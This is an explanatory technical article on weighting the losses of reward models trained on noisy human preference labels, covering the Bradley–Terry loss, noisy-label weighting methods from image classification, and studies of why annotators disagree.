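# Sample-weighted losses for training reward models on noisy human preference labels

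## Reward models, preference labels and the question of weighting

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers train it on many thousands of human comparisons, in each of which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. They then train a language model against the reward model's scores, which are used in place of annotators' judgments. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through the release of ChatGPT.

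Annotators often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that even annotators who had passed a screening test agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. This raises the question of whether every label should have the same influence on training. A long-standing method in classification is to multiply each example's loss by a weight, with lower weights for examples that are probably mislabelled or lie close to the boundary between two classes. Whether this works for reward models depends on what the disagreement consists of and how the standard training loss already handles it.

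### From choices to scores

Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people are usually asked to compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. In that project, as in others, the developers then discarded how strong each preference was and kept only whether A or B was preferred. The prompt, its two responses and this binary label form a preference pair. Collecting these labels is expensive (Lambert's example of a smaller data contract comes to about $500,000), so a method that discards some of them has to bring enough benefit to justify the money spent on them.

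To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives A an even chance of being chosen, a margin of 3 gives it about a 95% chance, and a margin of −3 about 5%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early application of the idea to deep learning, compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. As with Elo, only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both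 rewards doesn't change the prediction.

The network is usually an existing language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recent example of the standard recipe, started from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and trained it on human preference pairs for one pass through the data; longer training gave worse results.

Training means adjusting the parameters until the observed choices become as probable as possible. Write m for the margin, counting the response that the annotator marked first, so that a positive m means the model and the label agree. The loss for one pair is then

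ℓ = −log σ(m)

which is close to zero when the model gives the marked response a much higher reward and grows without limit as the model ranks the pair the other way. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression, the standard method for separating two classes, with a difference between rewards in the place of the usual score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, draws the same equivalence, and it is the reason anyone would expect tricks from classification to carry over at all.

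Once the reward model is trained, the language model generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. The penalty limits this movement because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Within that limit, training reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, including any errors it learned from the labels.

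### What the loss already does

During training, each pair pushes its own margin upward, and the strength of the push is the slope of the loss. The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). Dividing by σ(m), as the logarithm requires, leaves

dℓ/dm = −(1 − σ(m))

so the push has size 1 − σ(m). This is simply the probability that the model currently gives to the response the annotator rejected.

| Margin m | Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Size of the push, 1 − σ(m) |
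|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The loss gradient is about twenty times as large for a pair that the model ranks against its label by three points as for one that it ranks in agreement with its label by three points. Training that gives all pairs equal weight therefore still concentrates on the pairs where the model disagrees most with the label. This is useful when the labels are clean, because a large error means the model has more to learn. But it does harm when a label is wrong. If the model correctly scores A far above B, a mistaken label for B produces nearly the largest possible gradient.

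The factor 1 − σ(m) is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin m. But training changes the margin by updating the network's parameters, and *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the size of this update also depends on how far apart the two responses lie in the network's internal representation. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient still grew with the distance. Two programs that are identical except for one fatal bug lie close together, so the pair produces a weak update even when the model ranks it wrongly. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request lie far apart and produce a strong one. A weighting rule that treats similar wording as similar quality will down-weight some of the most instructive pairs.

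### Sample weights

A sample weight is a number wᵢ, zero or greater, that multiplies the loss of pair i. The total loss over n pairs becomes

L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ = Σ wᵢ · (−log σ(mᵢ))

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) applies this form to Bradley–Terry reward models. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the total as including the pair twice, and a weight of 0 removes the pair, so filtering a dataset is weighting that uses only 0 and 1.

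The push from pair i is now wᵢ(1 − σ(mᵢ)), so each weight multiplies a push that already varies with the margin, as the table shows. If a developer suspects that a pair at margin −3 is mislabeled and halves its weight, the pair's push is still about 0.48, roughly the same as that of a full-weight pair at margin 0 and ten times that of a full-weight pair at margin 3. Because weights cannot be negative, they can change the size of a label's push but not its direction, so the most a weight can do about a wrong label is reduce its push to zero.

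Methods differ in how they set each pair's weight. One of the training losses in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) multiplies a pair's loss by 10 if one response is graded "good" and the other "bad", by 3 if the grades are adjacent, and by 1 if they are equal. Xie and colleagues divide the loss by the distance between the two responses' representations, which increases the influence of near-identical pairs that have little effect under the plain loss. Driss and colleagues learn the weights by measuring how each one affects the trained model's performance on a small set of carefully chosen examples.

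Some research on noisy preference labels uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to reach the same goal. DPO treats β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) as the implicit reward of response y to prompt x, where π is the probability that the language model gives to the response and π_ref is the probability under the reference copy. Substituting this reward into −log σ(m) gives the DPO loss, whose gradient has the same factor 1 − σ(m). A sample weight therefore enters DPO at the same point as in reward-model training, so experiments on one give indirect evidence about the other. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model with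 the same data, loss and starting models, and found that DPO's implicit reward depends more on the particular words in a response. It often ranked responses less accurately, especially when they were paraphrased or translated, though it did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. A weight that reduces the effect of a bad label on DPO may therefore be correcting a weakness that a separate reward model has to a lesser degree.

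### One prompt, three pairs

A public preference dataset contains a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. Three pairs of responses to this prompt can illustrate three different reasons to doubt a label. The first two pairs are invented, and the third is real.

In the first pair, response A says that sterling silver tarnishes and needs occasional polishing, while response B says that it never tarnishes. An annotator might prefer A but click B by accident, or might not know about tarnish and honestly pick B, although the instructions put accuracy first. In both cases the correct label is A and the recorded label is flipped, meaning it is the opposite of what the annotator prefers or what the instructions require.

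The second pair is two short, accurate replies. One suggests matching the jewellery she usually wears, and the other matching whatever she tends to wear. This is a near-tie, a pair whose true reward margin is close to zero. The annotator has to choose one and might choose the other next week, and neither label would be a mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF study of text generation, describes substantial disagreement of this kind even among annotators who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent.

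The third pair comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). One response discusses style, personal preference and other considerations in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some annotators want the thorough answer and some want the short one, and these tastes are settled, so asking again would change few minds. A contested pair is one on which careful annotators disagree because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues found that differences over length were the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets they examined.

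The types can overlap, of course. People misclick on contested pairs too.

For each pair, the training program receives only a prompt, a response marked as chosen and a response marked as rejected. If a partly trained reward model scores the rejected response three points higher in all three pairs, the loss is 3.05 and the push is 0.95 each time, but the pairs should be treated differently. On the first pair, the push goes in the wrong direction and should be reversed, or at least ignored. On the near-tie, the push is useful, because the model is wrong to be 95% sure about two equivalent replies and the label moves its margin back toward zero. On the contested pair, the right treatment depends on what the score is for. If the aim is to predict what a random annotator would choose, and opinion splits evenly, the correct margin is zero. But two replies that nobody could tell apart would also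 have a margin of zero, whereas here half the annotators definitely prefer one reply and half definitely prefer the other.

More labels would help to separate the cases. If a hundred people judged the tarnish pair, most would choose A and the odd label for B would stand out. The other two pairs would both split roughly evenly, and researchers could tell indifference from differences in taste only by asking the same people again or looking at their stated reasons. Such records are scarce. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of how researchers treat variation in human labels, points out that major public preference datasets hold either one annotator's choice or a single consensus label.

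The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish near-ties, accidental clicks and contested pairs, because it has one reward per response and no term for differences between people. Under the model, labels are unreliable when the reward margin is near zero and almost perfect when it is large. At a margin of 8, only about one label in 3,000 should go to the worse response. Near-ties fit that pattern, but accidental clicks don't, because they are as likely on an obvious pair as on a hard one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) accounts for this by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, whatever the margin. Neither approach describes contested pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when people differ, the fitted score reflects a rule for combining their choices, which comes from the sampling and the loss, and there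 is no neutral "human preference" for it to recover.

### The question

A common remedy for noisy labels in classification is to give less weight to points near the decision boundary, where labels are least trustworthy. For a reward model, that boundary is a margin of zero, where both responses receive the same reward. Does this remedy help when training reward models?

There are reasons to doubt, before running any experiments, that down-weighting pairs near the decision boundary would help. Near-ties fall close to the boundary, as do evenly split contested pairs when a single score has to cover everyone. Flipped labels can occur anywhere and do the most damage far from the boundary, so the rule would mostly miss them. It would also reduce the influence of the labels that keep the model from being overconfident about near-ties, and it would down-weight real differences of opinion as if they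 were mistakes.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that comparisons in which annotators had expressed low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but still better to keep than to drop. Leaving out the annotators with lower agreement rates did not help either. These results count against giving doubtful labels a weight of zero. They leave open a weight between zero and one, and the lower usefulness of low-confidence labels arguably hints at one.

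The newer results from Driss and colleagues are more favourable. Their learned weights cut a reward model's loss on held-out science, mathematics and coding comparisons by 15% relative to unweighted training. However, their training data came from general users of a public chatbot-comparison site, so some of the gain may come from giving technical prompts more weight rather than from reducing the effect of noisy labels.

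## How weighted losses work in classification, and what they assume

Researchers developed most sample-weighting rules for image classifiers, and the rules conflict on which examples should get more weight. Much of the conflict comes from treating three different properties as one. An example is hard if the current classifier has a high loss on it, noisy if its label is wrong, and near the decision boundary if the classifier gives two classes roughly equal probability.

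Suppose a partly trained classifier sorts underwater photographs into scallops and sea urchins, and let p be the probability it gives to the recorded label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p. The reward-model loss has the same form, with σ(m) in place of p.

| Photograph | Recorded label | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: typical scallop | scallop (right) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B: blurred scallop | scallop (right) | 0.60 | 0.51 |
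| C: blurred scallop | urchin (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| D: typical scallop | urchin (wrong) | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| E: scallop under dark weed that resembles spines | scallop (right) | 0.05 | 3.00 |

D and E are hard, C and D are noisy, and B and C are near the boundary. D and E cause the most trouble because D's label is wrong and E's is right, yet they have the same p and the same loss, so any rule that uses only the classifier's current output has to treat them alike.

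### Weights that depend on the loss

The focal loss favours hard examples. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced it for object detectors, because most of the regions that a detector examines are easy background and their many small losses overwhelm the rest. In the form that *Focal Loss Dense Detector for Vehicle Surveillance* (2018) gives, but without its fixed weight for each class, the loss is

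FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ log p

A common choice is γ = 2. The factor (1 − p)² then cuts A's loss 400-fold, while any example with p below 0.5 keeps at least a quarter of its loss. D and E keep 90% of their loss, and their gradients grow by about 19% because the factor changes with p. The focal weight is label-dependent, meaning that it changes with the recorded label. The same typical scallop has a weight of 0.0025 with the right label and 0.90 with the wrong one.

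This suggests that the focal loss should do badly on noisy labels. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *SWIPENET*, blamed it for a rival detector's mistakes on poorly annotated underwater images, but the two detectors also used different networks. Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, used the same network with both losses and replaced half the labels of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, with random wrong ones. Accuracy was 75.2% with cross-entropy and 75.3% with the focal loss. This is weak evidence that the focal loss is safe in general, because they trained only the last two layers of a pretrained network, which limits how much noise the network can memorise.

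Low-loss selection rests on the opposite assumption. It gives a weight of 1 to the examples with the lowest losses and 0 to the rest, so that the share discarded is about the estimated share of wrong labels. The rationale is that networks learn common patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. In Co-teaching, a well-known version, two networks train side by side and each selects low-loss examples for the other. With an estimated noise rate of 40%, the rule would drop D and E from the five photographs, which removes one of the two wrong labels but also a correct one.

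Larger experiments show the same problem. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small classifier on the fixed outputs of the image model DINOv2 and compared the losses of correct and deliberately corrupted labels. The two loss distributions overlapped by 53% to 61%. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), correctly labelled skin images from two rare classes had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images. One selection method discarded every correctly labelled example of one of those classes early in training.

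Some methods try to separate hard but correct examples from wrong labels by using extra information. *Beyond Loss Values* (2026) follows each example's loss through training. Both kinds of example start with similar losses, but the losses of the correct examples then fall steadily while those of the wrong labels move erratically. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) compares several briefly trained networks. It assumes that a wrong label keeps a high loss in all of them, and that a correct example near the decision boundary changes position in the loss ranking from network to network, because small changes in data order shift the boundary. The first of these assumptions fails if the networks memorise the wrong labels, and the second fails if few examples lie near the boundary.

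A bounded loss puts a ceiling on how much any one label can add. Cross-entropy has no such ceiling. Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed in 2018, replaces −log p with

(1 − p^q) / q, where 0 < q ≤ 1

This loss never exceeds 1/q, and it approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches zero. Its gradient is p^q times the cross-entropy gradient, so switching to this loss is equivalent to weighting each example by p^q. With q = 0.7, the weight is 0.96 for A and 0.12 for D and E, nearly the reverse of the focal loss's weighting.

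*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) studied two other losses that reduce the influence of hard examples, Blurry Loss and Piecewise-zero Loss. It corrupted 10% of the CIFAR-100 labels and measured how far each recorded label's score was above or below the highest score among the other labels during training. With cross-entropy, these differences overlapped moderately between correct and corrupted labels. Both new losses separated the two groups better, and Piecewise-zero Loss separated them best. This makes bad labels easier to find, but a photograph like E still loses influence along with D.

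### Low loss together with high uncertainty

*Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (Shin, Ha and colleagues, 2020) examines why published methods with opposing strategies all reported improvements. Some emphasised uncertain examples while others excluded them, and some favoured examples with high losses while others favoured those with low losses. Shin and colleagues measured uncertainty as the variance of p over recent passes through the data, which is highest near the decision boundary.

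They found that wrong labels were easier to detect under symmetric noise than under asymmetric noise. Symmetric noise replaces a label with any of the other classes at random. The classifier's probability for such a label stays close to zero throughout training, so wrong labels stand out by their high loss and low variance. Asymmetric noise swaps labels between two particular classes, as when a person confuses two similar animals. Wrong labels then had almost the same range of losses and variances as correct ones. Preference labels have only two possible values, so wrong labels can't be spread over 99 other classes. They are therefore probably harder to detect in preference pairs than results on symmetric noise with many classes suggest.

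Only a minority of the examples that combined low loss with high uncertainty had wrong labels. Shin and colleagues therefore set

w ∝ √(p · Var(p))

and rescaled the weights to average 1. They also gave a weight of zero to examples that looked wrong on other grounds, such as a consistent prediction of a different class. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise they compared four versions of the weight:

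| Weighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 57.1% |
| Low loss only | 52.4% |
| High uncertainty only | 55.7% |
| Low loss and high uncertainty | 59.5% |

Each criterion hurt performance when used alone, but combining them gained 2.4 points. Ordinary training on the same data reached 45.3%. The equal-weights version seems to have kept the screening step. If so, removing suspicious examples accounts for about 12 of the 14 points gained, and the graded weights account for the rest.

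The method trained the model normally for 25 passes through the data, then computed the variance from a history of 15 passes. Developers often train reward models for a single pass, which leaves no such history. They would then have to estimate uncertainty in another way, for example from several separately trained models.

### SWIPENET: lowering weights, then raising them

SWIPENET detects sea cucumbers, urchins, scallops and starfish in underwater images, which are often so blurred that an annotated animal is hard to tell from the seabed. Its sample-weighted detection loss applies the same weight to the error in classifying an object and the error in placing a box around it. The weights come from an adaptation of AdaBoost, an older method that trains a series of classifiers and raises the weights of the examples the previous one got wrong.

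Every annotated object starts with the same weight. Chen and colleagues train a detector and run it on its own training images. An object counts as detected if some predicted box has the right class and overlaps the annotated box enough, meaning that the area the boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. If E is the weighted share of missed objects and C the number of classes, they compute

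a = log((1 − E) / E) + log(C − 1)

In the first stage, Chen and colleagues multiply the weight of each detected object by e^a and then rescale all the weights. Suppose the detector misses 20% of the objects and there are four classes. Then e^a = (0.8 / 0.2) × (4 − 1) = 12, and after rescaling, the missed objects' share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 2%. The next detector therefore trains almost entirely on objects that the previous one found. After two or three rounds, this produces what they call a "clean" detector.

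But some missed objects are real animals that look like the seabed, so the second stage reverses the rule. All weights return to their starting value, training resumes from the clean detector's parameters, and each round multiplies the weights of missed objects by e^a. In the same example, their share would rise from 20% to 75%. Finally, Chen and colleagues choose several second-stage detectors that make different mistakes and combine them.

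They tested the procedure on four datasets. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| Dataset | First detector | Best after lowering weights | Retrained from it with equal weights | Best after raising weights | Combined detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URPC2017 | 42.1 | 45.3 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 52.5 |
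| URPC2018 | 62.2 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 68.0 |
| URPC2019 | 57.6 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 63.9 |
| ChinaMM | 76.1 | 78.3 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 85.6 |

Lowering the weights of missed objects helped on every dataset, but only briefly. On URPC2017, training overfitted the easy objects, and the score fell to 40.5 in the fourth round and 37.2 in the fifth, well below that of the first detector. *Underwater object detection using Invert Multi-Class Adaboost with deep learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version of the method, which had no second stage and stopped before the decline. In the later work, Chen and colleagues chose the stopping round by its score on the test images, so the figures for this stage are somewhat inflated.

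Raising the weights of hard objects helped individual detectors less than the two-stage account suggests. Most of the second-stage gain came in the first round, when all the weights were equal, and the later rounds changed the result by between −0.2 and 1.9 points. Starting from the clean detector clearly helped, though some of that improvement may have come from the extra training. Combining detectors helped on all four datasets, and the reweighting may have contributed to this gain by making the detectors more varied.

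The order seems to matter. Ordinary AdaBoost, which raises the weights of missed objects from the start, performed worse than the first detector on all four datasets after eight rounds. But nobody had checked which annotations were wrong, so these experiments can't show how many of the down-weighted objects were noise.

### Weights learned against a validation set

A developer can learn the weights from held-out examples instead of fixing a rule in advance. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes two well-known approaches. One uses a small trusted set to learn a separate weight for each training example, and the other, Meta-Weight-Net, learns a function that assigns the weights. Driss and colleagues' method for reward models belongs to this family.

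*LossVal* (Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues, 2024) uses held-out validation examples to help weight the training examples. It gives each training example its own weight, starting at 1, and minimises the weighted loss multiplied by the square of a distance. The distance measures how much the weighted training inputs would have to be rearranged to match the validation inputs, so training examples that resemble the validation data gain weight. Because the distance ignores labels, this part of the method favours those examples whether or not their labels are correct.

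LiLAW learns only three numbers, α, β and δ, which all examples share. Let M be the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class, so that M = p when the prediction agrees with the recorded label. The weight of an example is the sum of three terms:

W = σ(αp − M) + σ(M − βp) + exp(−(δp − M)² / 2)

The first term is largest for easy examples, where p is high. The second is largest for hard examples, where the classifier is confident in another class. The third is meant to pick out moderate examples and peaks where δp = M. The parameters start at α = 10, β = 2 and δ = 6, and the method keeps α ≥ δ ≥ β ≥ 1.

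Training alternates between updating the classifier on a batch of training examples and updating the three numbers on a random batch from the validation set. The classifier stays fixed while the three numbers are updated, and vice versa. Validation labels may be as noisy as the training labels.

In the second update, the validation loss contains the same weights. The easiest way to reduce it is to make the weights smaller, so α always falls and β always rises, whatever the validation labels are, as Moturu and colleagues prove. Their worked example compares the weights at an early setting (α = 12, δ = 2, β = 1) and a later one (α = 8, δ = 6, β = 5). Between the two, photographs D and E would go from the lowest weight of the five (1.82, against 2.14 for A) to the highest (1.84, against 1.02 for A). LiLAW can therefore end up giving the most weight to the examples that low-loss selection discards.

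LiLAW still improved accuracy. With half the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.2% on average over five runs. The gain grew to 3.2 points with 80% wrong labels and disappeared with clean ones. With half the labels wrong, accuracy rose on each of ten medical image datasets, by 0.4 to 20 points. On Clothing-1M, a dataset of a million photographs from shopping sites with naturally noisy labels, LiLAW reached 71.4%, against 69.2% for cross-entropy, 69.8% for generalised cross-entropy and 70.2% for Co-teaching.

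Other results from the same work make it less clear why LiLAW helps. With 20% of the training labels wrong, the gain was 0.67 points with a clean validation set and 0.59 with one in which 90% of labels were wrong. Moturu and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also suggests that the validation labels contribute little information about which training labels to trust. On CIFAR-100, the choice of which layers to train mattered much more than the weights. With half the labels wrong and no LiLAW, training the whole network gave 46.3% accuracy, and training only the last two layers gave 74.7%. Training those two layers on only the correctly labelled half of the data gave 74.3%, so wrong labels scattered over 99 classes did surprisingly little damage in that setting.

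### Opposite weights near the boundary

The designs give the five photographs these weights. Each weight multiplies the ordinary loss, except for the bounded loss, where it multiplies the gradient. The uncertainty weights are based on an assumed recent standard deviation in p of 0.15 for the blurred photographs and 0.02 for the others, and are scaled so that B's weight is 1. Weights can be compared only within a column.

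| Photograph | Focal, γ = 2 | Low-loss selection | Bounded, q = 0.7 | Low loss, high uncertainty | LiLAW, early | LiLAW, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: typical, right | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 2.14 | 1.02 |
| B: blurred, right | 0.16 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.08 |
| C: blurred, wrong | 0.36 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 2.52 | 1.33 |
| D: typical, wrong | 0.90 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.82 | 1.84 |
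| E: unusual, right | 0.90 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.82 | 1.84 |

B and C lie near the boundary. The focal loss raises their weight relative to A's, and the bounded loss lowers it. Shin and colleagues' rule gives them the highest weights, as LiLAW does early on. None of the columns gives B a high weight and C a low one.

Other methods remove boundary examples, those for which η(x), the true probability that an example with features x belongs to the first of two classes, is within a small distance of 1/2. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives a theoretical justification for doing so. Under the Tsybakov margin condition, which assumes that boundary examples are rare enough, the band around 1/2 can narrow as the dataset grows until it contains a negligible share of the data. Preference data may break this condition. If a fixed share of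 pairs are exact ties, with η(x) = 1/2, they stay inside the band however narrow it becomes.

Discarding uncertain examples can lose a substantial amount of useful information when data is scarce. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) examined FixMatch, a method that trains on its own predictions for unlabelled images, but only when they are confident. For each image, the paper divided the distance to the centre of its true class by the distance to the nearest other class, so a ratio of 1 marks the boundary. The median ratio was 0.43 for accepted images and 0.99 for rejected ones. The confidence threshold was mostly removing images near the class boundaries, which the classifier still had to learn.

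Experiments haven't settled whether to favour uncertain examples or low-loss ones either. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, Shin and colleagues found that a method favouring uncertain examples raised accuracy from 45.3% to 50.3%, while a method favouring low-loss, consistent examples raised it to 52.8%. With two other network designs, the method favouring uncertain examples did worse than ordinary training.

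### What the designs assume

Not every design needs all of these assumptions, but each relies on several of them.

1. Each example has one true label. The experiments with artificial noise could count a label as wrong because they knew the correct class. A contested pair has no equivalent of that class.
2. Wrong labels are a minority everywhere. The theoretical argument for LiLAW requires each class to keep its own label more often than it receives any other. With 100 classes this can hold even if most labels are wrong, but with two possible labels the flip rate has to be below one half. If most annotators prefer a confident falsehood, the correct labels will be the ones with high loss.
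3. Errors are independent of the features or follow a known pattern. Annotators who mistake length for quality break this assumption, because a reward model can learn their mistake from the text as easily as it learns quality.
4. High loss signals a wrong label. Low-loss selection and bounded losses depend on this. The focal loss depends on something close to the opposite, that high loss marks what the model still has to learn.
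5. Boundary points add little. This is more plausible for a classifier, which only has to put each example on the correct side, than for a reward model, which also has to learn how small the margin is.
6. A trusted set exists for the methods that need one. Someone has to supply labels that are more reliable than the training labels, on examples that resemble the intended use.

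## Finding out why annotators disagree

Before choosing a weight, a developer with noisy preference labels needs an audit, in which people re-examine a sample of the labels and estimate how many are flipped, how many come from near-ties and how many reflect real differences of opinion. A single noise rate can combine all three. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists estimated noise rates of 4% for HelpSteer, 39% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. If 48% of SHP's labels were flipped, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 52% of them. The estimate more likely includes many pairs on which nobody made a mistake.

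### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. They chose a response or declared a tie, and marked each preference as significant or slight. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators. They scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between the scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference.

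Annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. Cohen's κ, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

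The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Does "pretend you are a postgresql server" ask for a description or a simulated command line? | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | A long or a short answer about necklaces | 38% | 44% |
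| Format | Numbered lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes written in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical to make an explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the government | 5% | 4% |
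| Two kinds of refusal | How to reject a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | Whether a false statement spoils the answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste or unclear prompts. By their count, factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. The table has no row for annotators who clicked the wrong button. The closest category to flipped labels is the last row, mistakes in the responses, because an annotator who overlooks a false statement may choose the response that the instructions count as worse.

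### What the samples can't show

The missing row matters because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts. A reader can see that one response is 300 words longer than the other, but not whether the dissenting annotator cared about length or made a mistake. The researchers developed their list of causes on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each, and their agreement was moderate (κ of 0.59 and 0.58).

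Accidental clicks can produce a lot of disagreement. If each of four annotators has a 5% chance of clicking the wrong response on a pair they would otherwise all decide the same way, the chance of at least one wrong click is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Most of those pairs would also differ in length or format, which could seem to explain the split. It is still plausible that taste causes most disagreement, since people do prefer different lengths, but this needs confirmation from the annotators themselves.

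The percentages also depend on which pairs were sampled. Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs on which every preference was slight, which removed many near-ties. Near-ties are common in the same data. After removing pairs with very long texts, *ResponseRank* (2025) found that 26% of the individual MultiPref judgments were ties. The samples also contain no pairs on which everyone agreed, so they can't reveal mistakes that all the annotators made.

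The divergence rates also depend on the number of annotators. If nine people in ten would prefer the same response, three annotators will disagree 27% of the time and five will disagree 41% of the time. The 39% and 24% rates are therefore not directly comparable as measures of how controversial the two datasets are.

How often each cause occurs depends on the prompts. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from an Anthropic collection of harmful requests, which probably explains why disputes about safety and refusal style were common there and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. The samples are also small. Even if the percentages come from 100 pairs, the 38% for verbosity has a margin of error of about ten points. A developer can use the ten causes as a checklist, but their rates may differ in other data.

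### When a dissenting label is an error

Whether a label is wrong depends on the instructions annotators were given. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a single standard set out in detailed guidelines, whatever they think themselves. In descriptive annotation, they are invited to give their own views, and the dataset works like a survey.

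Under prescriptive guidelines, a label is an error if it departs from the guidelines, even if the annotator sincerely prefers the response they chose. Disagreement means either that someone applied the guidelines wrongly or that the guidelines don't settle the case. In descriptive annotation, a label is an error only if it misreports the annotator's view, for example because of a misclick or a misread prompt. A split vote may then contain no errors, and κ measures how subjective the task is rather than how good the labels are.

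The annotator who doesn't know about tarnish has given a flipped label if the guidelines put accuracy first, but in an opinion survey the same label accurately records an uninformed preference. In descriptive annotation, neither the choice of the long answer about necklaces nor the choice of the short one is an error. Under prescriptive guidelines, one of those choices is wrong if there is a rule about length. If there is no such rule, the disagreement shows where the guidelines need to be clearer.

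Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

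(Fleiss' κ is a version of the measure for more than two annotators.) Telling people to apply criteria made no difference unless the guidelines spelled the criteria out. Many preference projects resemble the third group, because they ask for the "more helpful" response without saying how to trade accuracy against brevity. High agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, though, because annotators can consistently apply a bad standard.

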